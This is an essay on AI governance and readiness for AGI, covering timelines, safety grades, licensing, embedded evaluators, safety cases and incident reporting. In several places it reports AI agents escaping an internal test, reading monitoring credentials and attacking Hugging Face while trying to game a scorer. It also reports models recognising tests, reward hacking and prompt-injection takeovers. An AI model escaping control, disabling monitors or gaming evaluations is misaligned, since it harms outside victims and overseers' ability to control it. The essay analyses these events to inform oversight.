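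Brundage used "readiness" to mean, roughly, being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find his statement controversial. He treated whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time as a separate question, since they could be unready at the time and still be on track. He thought the gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career. He now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage*.

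His first claim does not prove that the world is also off track. Nobody is ready for a technology that is still many years away, and that alone is no cause for alarm. Showing that society is off track also requires an argument about time.

### The argument in steps

Brundage did not set out a formal argument, but people who share his worry usually rely on something like this:

1. AGI may arrive within a certain period, say the next five years.
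2. Governing it safely would take certain capacities, such as reliable tests and officials with the power to act on the results.
3. Society lacks some of these capacities.
4. Building them will take longer than the period in step 1.
5. So developers should slow down, or governments and companies should prepare faster.

The claim that society is "not ready" is only step 3 of the argument. The claim that it is "not on track" depends on steps 1, 2 and 4 as well. The conclusion also requires the judgement that meeting AGI unprepared would be worse than the downsides of delaying it or preparing for it.

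That judgement is easy to accept for most kinds of preparation, because better tests and incident reports would be useful even if AGI never came. Slowing down may require stronger evidence than preparing faster, since it could delay new medicines and might achieve little unless rivals slowed down too.

### How soon AGI might arrive

Forecasts made in 2026 are decades apart. The blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #195* in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, but might not. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave his odds for an AI system that builds its own successor without human help, according to The Decoder. The volunteer forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions on general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the longest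 estimates.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Zvi | AI researchers become superintelligent | Possibly within a year |
| Clark | An AI system builds its successor with no human involved | About 30% likely by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, a reading test and a school maths exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
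| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder Turing test, answers expert questions, writes code and assembles a model car with a robot | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart partly because one question requires a robot. Clark and the institute's experts could both be right, since a system might learn to build its own successor while remaining worse than a good therapist or tax lawyer. The readiness argument depends on when a system becomes dangerous enough to require new kinds of oversight. A system that can do AI research alone would probably reach that point well before it beat top professionals at everything.

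Step 1 holds even on the long forecast. The institute's median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100, and a date of 2050 if it does, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Spread evenly over 24 years, that is about 8% in the next five. The experts may not spread it evenly, and AGI arriving before society is ready would not necessarily lead to disaster. But an 8% chance is still too high to ignore when the possible harm is so large.

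There are reasons to distrust both ends of the range. Anthropic benefits if investors believe Clark is right. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) gives no single date. It presents four OECD scenarios for 2030, from stagnation to acceleration, and describes a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic speed-up as all plausible. Rejecting step 1 requires confidence that AGI is far off, and it is hard to see what could justify that confidence now.

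### What is missing

Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report* after their 2023 summit in England. More than 30 people wrote this second edition under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Companies, campaign groups, and nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed a draft, but the writers decided the final content. They summarised research published before December 2025 and made no policy recommendations.

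Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be afterwards. Models have also become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves differently in tests could reach customers with dangerous abilities nobody has noticed. Users can still sometimes get around safeguards by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose internal numbers the developer has published for anyone to download.

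The institutional gaps are at least as serious. Developers have reasons to keep evidence to themselves, and rapid development makes it harder for governments to build expertise. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most of these measures were voluntary.

Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, which they defined as a system operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Five months later, OpenAI's agents spent days attacking other computers without the company's knowledge. People regained control, so the attack does not strictly contradict the finding, but it makes the finding less reassuring because governments also have to be ready for temporary losses of control.

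The other main assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine AI developers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators that they could weight as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is 0. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* gives the top three scores.

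| Company | Overall grade | One change the reviewers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Restore its earlier commitment to pause |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Stop leaders from overriding the internal safety advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Settle who has the authority to make safety decisions |
| xAI | F | Build a substantial safety team |
| DeepSeek | F | Publish a full safety framework |
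| Mistral | F | Take the most severe risks seriously |

Meta came fourth, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also finished above xAI. Companies got their lowest marks for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful systems. None did better than a C-, and most got a D or worse. These grades are little better than those in the previous edition in December 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that every company got a D or an F.

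These grades are informed opinions, not measurements. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the seven disagreed. Several of them, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, have warned about extreme risks from AI for years, and another panel might have graded less harshly. A company that publishes little may also get a lower grade than its practices deserve.

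But the reviewers told OpenAI to assess the risks of using models inside the company before widespread internal use, and that advice looks better in hindsight than most forecasts do. Their evidence ended more than a month before agents escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's November policy now requires a safety review before internal use.

The reviewers also criticised Chinese companies for leaving the most severe risks entirely to their government, which they called "complete passivity". In the United States, by contrast, officials often rely on companies to set their own standards and report their own accidents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that this voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have a lasting replacement.

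Some of the missing capacity has started to appear since June. In December, the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Some of them test for reward hacking, the kind of cheating behind the July attack. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. A gap that wide suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce reward hacking, although a model might also cheat less when it recognises that it is being tested.

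Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, and an OpenAI model ranked first in reward hacking. There is no sign that his two roles affected the result, but a field where the same few people test the models and oversee the companies does not yet have enough independent experts. Step 3 therefore still holds, though less completely than when Brundage resigned.

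### How long preparation takes

The usual evidence for step 4 is the EU AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the power to enforce it against general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a date that BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives. In those five years and three months, AI went from little-known text generators to agents that could hack into companies.

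Other measures have taken much less time.

| Measure | Starting point | In effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Enforcement from August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government announces a task force, April 2023 | Institute opens, November 2023 | About 6 months |
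| Outside auditors under the White House accord | Signing, September 2026 | Companies due to hire them by the end of December 2026 | 3 months |

The faster measures are also the weaker ones. The British institute cannot demand access to a model, the accord is not binding, and the fines under SB 53 are small. The one-year figure for California also understates how long the state took, because the governor had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The EU's rules took longest partly because the Act covers many other uses of AI and 27 countries had to agree on it. A narrower law for a few frontier developers would probably take less than five years.

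Governments can also act quickly without a new law. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed what the model could do. It had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two of its models over concerns about hacking. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Two days later, agents running on that model and an unreleased one broke into Hugging Face. Officials had delayed a release within weeks, but they were considering what customers might do with the model, not what OpenAI was doing with it.

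The science of AI safety may take longer than the law. An agency can have the power to fine a developer and still lack a test that shows whether a model is safe. The scientific problem is also harder. Evan Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and no legislature can set a date for a scientific discovery. Step 4 is doubtful for legal powers if governments act soon, but nobody knows how long the scientific work will take, so nobody can honestly promise that it will be finished in time.

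### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments have good reason to start early if preparation takes years, but the British scholar David Collingridge explained why that is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people know too little about its effects to regulate it well. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an early British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. When the real problems became obvious decades later, whole cities had already grown up around driving.

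The EU AI Act illustrates both halves of the dilemma. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, such as screening job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models, which can be put to many uses. Legislators added such rules only as these models spread. By the time the Commission could enforce them, some of the developers were among the most valuable companies in the world.

Society increasingly depends on AI companies. Pension savers now own Anthropic's shares through index funds, and cloud providers and lenders are counting on its payments. All of them could lose money if a government ordered a long pause, so a pause will be harder to order in 2028 than it would have been in 2024.

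Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may lock in measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Evidence about AI also goes out of date unusually fast. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving so quickly that they had to update the report's first edition within a year.

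Collingridge recommended decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For AI, this advice favours measures that provide information and are easy to repeal, such as incident reporting and laws with an expiry date. It also counts against releasing open-weight models with dangerous abilities, because nobody can undo the release.

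His approach assumes that people will get the chance to correct a mistake, as they did with cars after great harm. If a system escaped control permanently, people could not regulate it later. This possibility is the best reason to accept some clumsy rules early, but how clumsy the rules can be and still be worth accepting depends on how likely a permanent loss of control is, and experts disagree enormously about that.

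### Critics who reject the idea of AGI

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, rejects step 1 of the argument. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he calls AGI an illusion that distracts people from governing the digital technology they have. He thinks believers in AGI wrongly assume that machine intelligence can be unlimited in scope, that machines will develop goals of their own, and that superior intelligence brings physical power. In his view, when a system does something unexpected, its designers have usually rewarded the wrong thing, and the ordinary law for each field can deal with the results.

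The attack on Hugging Face partly supports Mueller. The agents were trying to get around a scorer, which is much closer to badly designed rewards than to a machine with ambitions. They were also not all-powerful, since Hugging Face shut them out. But they did real damage without being AGI or having a will of their own. If "agents that can break into most companies" replaces "AGI" in the five steps, Mueller's three objections no longer apply to the argument. Ordinary law was not ready for those agents, as the trouble with intent under the hacking statute showed.

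The AI Now Institute is more concerned about who benefits from talk of AGI. It argues that such a vague and large promise can justify almost anything. For example, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has dismissed worries about data centres' effect on the climate by saying that people are not set up to solve climate change and AI is more likely to do so. The institute also thinks that warnings of extinction help the industry, because they make flawed products look powerful and encourage an arms race with China. Nurses, parents and workers, who know how AI affects their own hospitals, schools and jobs, lose influence to people who build models.

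AI Now's argument has some historical support. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The programme fell well short of its goals. AI Now also cites the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 84% of respondents thought neural networks were insufficient for AGI. Tech Policy Press' *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent* adds that 77% would put AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

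The survey predates the models of 2026, but AI Now's criticism of benchmarks has held up better. AI Now wrote in 2025 that tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, measure only a narrow ability to answer closed questions. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath. The result is extraordinary, but it does not show that the model can do the other things companies promise, such as curing cancer.

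AI Now's objection applies mainly to step 5. Talk of AGI has often led governments to conclude that they must help their own companies win, and Jay Clayton's remark about the risk of not being first fits that pattern. But the argument isn't unsound just because it has been used badly. Legislators can require developers to report incidents and open their tests to inspection without taking a position on AGI, and those measures would also help with today's harms.

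### Slow diffusion and ordinary adaptation

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against step 4 in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and changing how people work, which takes years more. Factories gained little from electricity for about four decades after the first power stations, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, reaching AGI would not be a sudden event, and societies would have decades to adapt through ordinary laws, insurance and professional standards.

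The 2026 evidence on how quickly AI is spreading is mixed. Bengio and colleagues found that people had taken up AI faster than personal computers, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. They found no effect on total employment so far, although demand for early-career workers had weakened in some jobs exposed to AI, such as writing. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that asking a chatbot for a recipe requires far less change than reorganising a factory. They may well be right that there is time to prepare for the effects on employment and productivity.

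But an accident in a laboratory can happen before a model is widely adopted. No customer had ever used the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face. If the main danger comes from what developers build and test internally, the time available depends on how fast capabilities grow, not on how fast other people adopt them. AI research may also be an exception to slow adoption, since developers can use a new model in their own work the day they finish it.

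The July attack still supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that familiar methods can provide much of the remedy. OpenAI could have isolated its agents properly and written clear rules about who may stop a test without any new science. But the attack also undermines the comfort Narayanan and Kapoor take from slow diffusion.

### Learning through use

Other critics think nobody can become ready for AGI in advance. People learned to deal with email fraud by receiving fraudulent emails, and these critics expect people to learn to live with advanced AI by using slightly less advanced AI first. OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued that releasing more capable systems gradually gives the public and institutions time to understand them and adapt. On this view, a slowdown could leave people less prepared, because they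 would have less experience with AI when a much more capable system arrived.

There are good reasons to favor resilience. Bengio and colleagues expect safeguards to fail sometimes, so they want societies to strengthen critical infrastructure and build institutions that can respond to new threats. People can also learn quickly from an accident, as they did in the months after July. By October OpenAI had better monitoring and a faster way to stop its models, and the White House had demanded prompt reports of incidents.

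But Hugging Face bore much of the burden of that education without having agreed to it. Public releases could hardly have prepared anyone for a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Iterative deployment teaches people about products, but they learn about internal systems only when something goes wrong and somebody discloses it.

Adapting in a hurry can cause damage too. Zvi noted a rise in cyber incidents in November, and most of those affected insisted that nobody had attacked them. AI had overloaded some systems, and staff had crashed others while rushing to install security fixes. This is one blogger's summary, not a count, but it is what we would expect if AI finds flaws faster than people can safely repair them.

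Weaker organisations will also have more to adapt to. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers who hid instructions in the material a model was reading took control of Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. They succeeded 94.3% of the time with one of Nvidia's open-weight models, according to iAfrica. A bank can afford the safer model and a team to watch it, but a small clinic that runs a free model on its own computers may not learn about the danger until it loses its patients' records.

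## What readiness would require and who would judge it

Readiness means arranging, before a possible AGI exists, for somebody to test it, warn its users and pay for any damage. A clinic that runs a free AI model would be safer with the same arrangements. Brundage's definition of readiness is too broad to check directly, but six narrower tests cover most of it.

| Test | Who is responsible | Evidence of success | State in December 2026 |
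|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can find out what a system can do | Developers and outside evaluators | Early tests predict what the system later does, including inside the company | Partly met. METR has staff inside Anthropic, but models increasingly recognise tests |
| Someone can stop it | Executives, boards and legislators | Somebody independent of the project has stopped a run, at least in a drill | Partly met. OpenAI says it can cut off a model within 35 seconds, but no official clearly has the power to halt training |
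| Developers report incidents | Developers and legislators | Officials hear of an escape before its victims discover it | Partly met. Europe and California have reporting laws, but California's may not cover an escape that injures nobody |
| An independent body may refuse permission | Legislators | The body can say no before training and before use, and has the staff to judge | Mostly unmet. The EU can restrict sales, and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release |
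| Victims can get compensation | Legislators, courts and developers | A victim collects without having to prove intent, even if the developer is bankrupt | Mostly unmet. American bills to close the gaps have not passed |
| The same rules bind rivals | Governments, acting together | American and Chinese developers accept checks that both sides trust | Unmet. The White House accord is voluntary, and the US–China dialogue includes no inspections |

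A country might be ready for one model and unprepared for its successor, so a finding of readiness has to name the kind of system it covers. Passing one test of readiness doesn't make up for failing another. An official who has the power to refuse permission but cannot find out what a system does can only guess whether to refuse, and a fast off switch is useless if nobody knows that AI agents have escaped.

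### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other dangerous industries have used them for decades. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must explain in writing why its platform is safe, and the regulator must accept the explanation before the platform may run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

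A safety case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. Suppose a company wants to run a hacking test like the one that went wrong in July. It claims that no agent will harm an outside computer, and it argues for this in three steps.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agents have no route to the internet | Hired hackers spent two weeks looking for a way out, and engineers closed the one they found | Agents may find flaws that people missed |
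| If an agent gets out, a monitor will notice | Staff staged 200 escapes and the monitor caught them all | Real escapes may not look like staged ones |
| Staff can then stop the agent before it does harm | In drills, a shutdown took 40 seconds | Some damage takes less time than that |

A monitor that misses 1.5% of escapes would still have about a 5% chance of catching 200 out of 200, since 0.985²⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A careful reviewer would therefore allow for a miss rate of up to 1.5%, even after that result. If the company puts the chance of an escape at 2% per test, the chance of an unnoticed escape is up to 0.02 × 0.015, or 0.03%, per test. Over 500 tests a year, the chance of at least one unnoticed escape is up to about 14%.

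The multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent, which is the weakest part of the case. In July, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's security monitoring. If any agent skilled enough to escape can also switch off the monitor, the risk of an unnoticed escape is 2% per test, and one is almost certain during the year. The company might never have examined the independence assumption if it hadn't been required to write the argument down.

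A safety case, which is a written argument that a system is safe, helps only if the people preparing it are willing to find that the system is unsafe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

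In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi similarly worries about who would decide what AI companies' risk reports must contain and whether they are good enough. He also points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own, so a company can treat the official document as paperwork.

OpenAI took the position in September 2026 that safety cases should precede frontier training. That is the right time to require them, since a model can do harm during testing, as happened in July, but it is also when they are hardest to write, because there is no model to test. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as how accurately the company predicted the abilities of its earlier models and how well it protects its computers. A company at that stage cannot show that the finished system will be safe, but it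 might be able to show that staff will test the model at set points and halt the run if the model's abilities get ahead of the safeguards.

A developer that makes a safety case is accountable to whoever can reject the case. If only the developer's own managers can reject it, they may be under pressure to accept a weak one.

### Licensing

Licensing would give an outside body the power to reject the case. It would also shift the burden of proof to the company, which would have to show that its system is safe enough before going ahead. Without licensing, a company may go ahead unless an official shows that its system is dangerous.

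Under a 1938 American law, a company could normally sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Since 1962 the agency has had to approve each drug first. The difference matters when the evidence is unclear. Suppose officials review ten AI models, and tests show that four are safe and one is dangerous but leave doubt about the other five. Nine models go ahead if officials have to prove danger, but only four do if developers have to prove safety. Tests of AI often leave doubt, so requiring proof of safety would hold back some harmless and useful models along with the dangerous ones.

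Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* came close to proposing a licence in June 2026. It called for independent experts to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a government agency could then block or withdraw any model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aircraft have to pass an inspection. But if the agency had to prove the risk was unacceptable, the burden of proof would stay with the government.

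His November proposals apply earlier in development. They include requiring companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei also thinks that obeying such a law should not protect a company from liability and that states should be free to set stricter rules.

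Officials need a trigger they can check without settling whether a system is AGI. The usual choice is computing power, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computing, so any fixed number goes out of date. Test results are a better guide to danger, but they come too late to inform the decision to start training. A workable scheme would probably use computing power to decide who needs permission to train a model, and test results to decide who needs permission to use it, including inside the company.

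Critics object that licences protect the companies that already have them. When Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, they accused him of wanting to shut out competitors. If an application cost $20 million, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it, while a start-up that had raised $100 million would spend 20% of its money. The incumbents would also have the most staff to spare for advising the agency on its standards.

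Legislators have tried to spare small companies. According to Lawfare, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose some duties only on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though start-ups dispute that this frees them from the burden. A revenue threshold also misses well-funded companies with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. Computing power is a fairer threshold, since a company that can pay for a frontier training run can usually afford an application. Entrenchment would become a more serious problem if legislators lowered the threshold until it covered ordinary software firms.

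A licensed developer would answer to the agency, and the agency to the legislature and the courts. Companies would appeal against refusals. People who thought a licence was reckless should be able to appeal against it too, or the agency would hear complaints from only one side.

### Embedded evaluators and the pace of development

A licensing agency needs some facts from sources other than the applicant, as the American aviation authority learned from Boeing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies, with the same continuing access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He wrote that "embedded evaluators can check at the level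 of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

Evaluators are the first step of Amodei's plan to slow the industry down. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls evaluators the key step because each company would need to know that its rivals were keeping to the agreed pace. He says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying weak models to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that researchers could learn a lot from an extra year or two with today's models, which can deceive and hack.

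Anthropic immediately committed to the first step of its CEO's three-step plan, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them from the public would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

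Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms with METR that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space, and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined information from their reports but cannot veto their findings, and METR may publicly object to a removal. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

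Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be expert and independent, and rules out any who own shares in the company. But Anthropic still chooses the evaluators. Bovens's definition of accountability involves questions, judgement and consequences. METR can ask questions and pass judgement, but the only consequence it can impose is bad publicity.

METR had already been studying Anthropic under a separate arrangement, and its findings show the value and limits of access. Over about 11 weeks, its researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and thought that AI's help with the research was the main reason, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The plausible range was wide, from 1.3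 to 3 times the earlier rate, and the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, which no outsider could have discovered without seeing the private data.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but a regulator bound to secrecy could read the same evidence without publishing it.

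Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks have teams of resident examiners, and six people could spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. According to thezvi, evaluators are also not getting the full employee-like access that the companies promised.

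On 30 November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and rules on the overall pace. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build a more capable one, and regulators could extend the wait, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has also delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

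If each model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, even if training takes no time. A 60-day wait allows six, and Anthropic's 14-day trial allows 26, so the trial tests the procedure more than it limits speed. The rule doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, so it would allow a single large jump. Evaluators would have to check that nobody used the new model before the wait ended, which would be hard in a company whose staff use AI for most of their programming.

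### Reporting incidents and planning for emergencies

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Two years later the American government opened a confidential reporting system for near misses. NASA runs it, removes the names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports an honest mistake within ten days normally avoids a penalty.

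A similar rule for AI would require a report whenever an agent gets past the limits its operators set, even if it does no harm. Developers would have a day or two to notify a public body, which would warn anyone in danger and pass the technical lessons to other companies. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the forbidden internet access that its staff saw in late May 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

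Developers could reply that officials would receive too many trivial reports, that a leaked report would teach criminals new methods, and that lawyers could use every report as an admission. They might also stop looking for escapes so that they have none to report. Legislators can address some of these problems by keeping near-miss reports confidential, punishing concealment much more severely than the incident itself, and leaving victims free to sue over actual harm. Embedded evaluators would give officials a second source when a company fails to report an incident. The volume problem is real, since California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but an agency that received 80 reports would at least know that something was wrong.

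Somebody also has to be ready to act on the reports. Amodei fears that by sometime in 2027 a swarm like the one in July could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is one executive's guess, but governments plan for less likely disasters. A plan would name the official authorized to order cloud companies to switch off particular machines, provide a way for that official and the companies to talk when the internet is down, and set how long hospitals and banks must be able to work offline. Officials and companies would then have to rehearse the plan.

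The power to switch off data centres is dangerous in itself. A mistaken order could close hospitals it was meant to protect, and a government could use the power against critics. The official should therefore have to explain each order to the legislature or a court within days.

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American regulators required every nuclear reactor to have a workable emergency plan before it could run at full power. By then, the Shoreham plant on Long Island was already well under construction. In 1983 the county decided that it could not evacuate residents in time, and the plant, which cost about $6 billion, never went into commercial operation. If governments want emergency plans for AI, they should ask for them before developers commit the money to a training run, because saying no afterwards will be much harder.

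### International agreements, public ownership and prohibition

All these measures work better if they cover every developer. *Coordinated Pausing*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when tests reveal a dangerous ability and resume only after meeting safety thresholds.

| Version | Whom developers answer to | Main weakness |
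|---|---|---|
| Each developer pauses voluntarily | The public | A company can carry on if its customers don't mind |
| Developers agree on when to pause | One another | The deal may break competition law |
| One auditor tests everyone's models, and all pause if any model fails | The auditor | Careful companies may leave after a careless one fails |
| The law requires tests and pauses | The state | The law stops at the border |

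International rivalry is also the main difficulty with Amodei's plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies". Amodei does want to keep advanced chips from China, which makes it harder to persuade Beijing that a slowdown is about safety.

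Amodei's September essay also links to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Only readers who remember who signed such a letter can hold the signatories to it. In March 2023 Musk signed one calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and he founded xAI the same year. A letter can still show politicians that an idea has support, but not that anyone will comply.

**A United Nations agency.** The futurist Jerome Glenn chairs an expert panel on AGI for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former presidents of that assembly. The panel can advise but has no authority over governments. Glenn (2026) wants the General Assembly to consider four measures:

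- an observatory that tracks progress towards AGI and gives member states early warnings
- an international system for certifying that an AGI is secure and under control
- a framework convention, a treaty that sets shared aims and leaves the details for later, with limits that no developer may cross
- a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI, perhaps like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

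He also thinks national licensing and the UN agency must exist before anyone releases an AGI on the internet. Developers would then answer to their own governments, and governments would answer to the agency and to one another.

Glenn concedes that AGI would be much harder to manage than nuclear energy, since uranium is not smarter than people and cannot rewrite its own atomic code. An AI agency modelled on the nuclear one would also have least power over the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, because it would report countries to the Security Council, where both have a veto. The Trump administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The observatory looks the most achievable of the four, because it needs only information and no power to compel anybody.

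Glenn's research organisation, The Millennium Project, has tried to work out what such a treaty would contain. For *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), his team put 22 questions to 55 experts and prominent figures from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the EU and Russia. The questions included what powers a UN convention would need to be effective, and how anyone could audit an AGI continuously instead of certifying it once. The second question matters because a certificate means little for a system that changes every few weeks. But the experts chose which questions to answer, and the team took some answers from public statements, so the study collects opinions but doesn't measure how common they are. The organisation planned to put the unresolved questions to several hundred lawyers, regulators and AI leaders.

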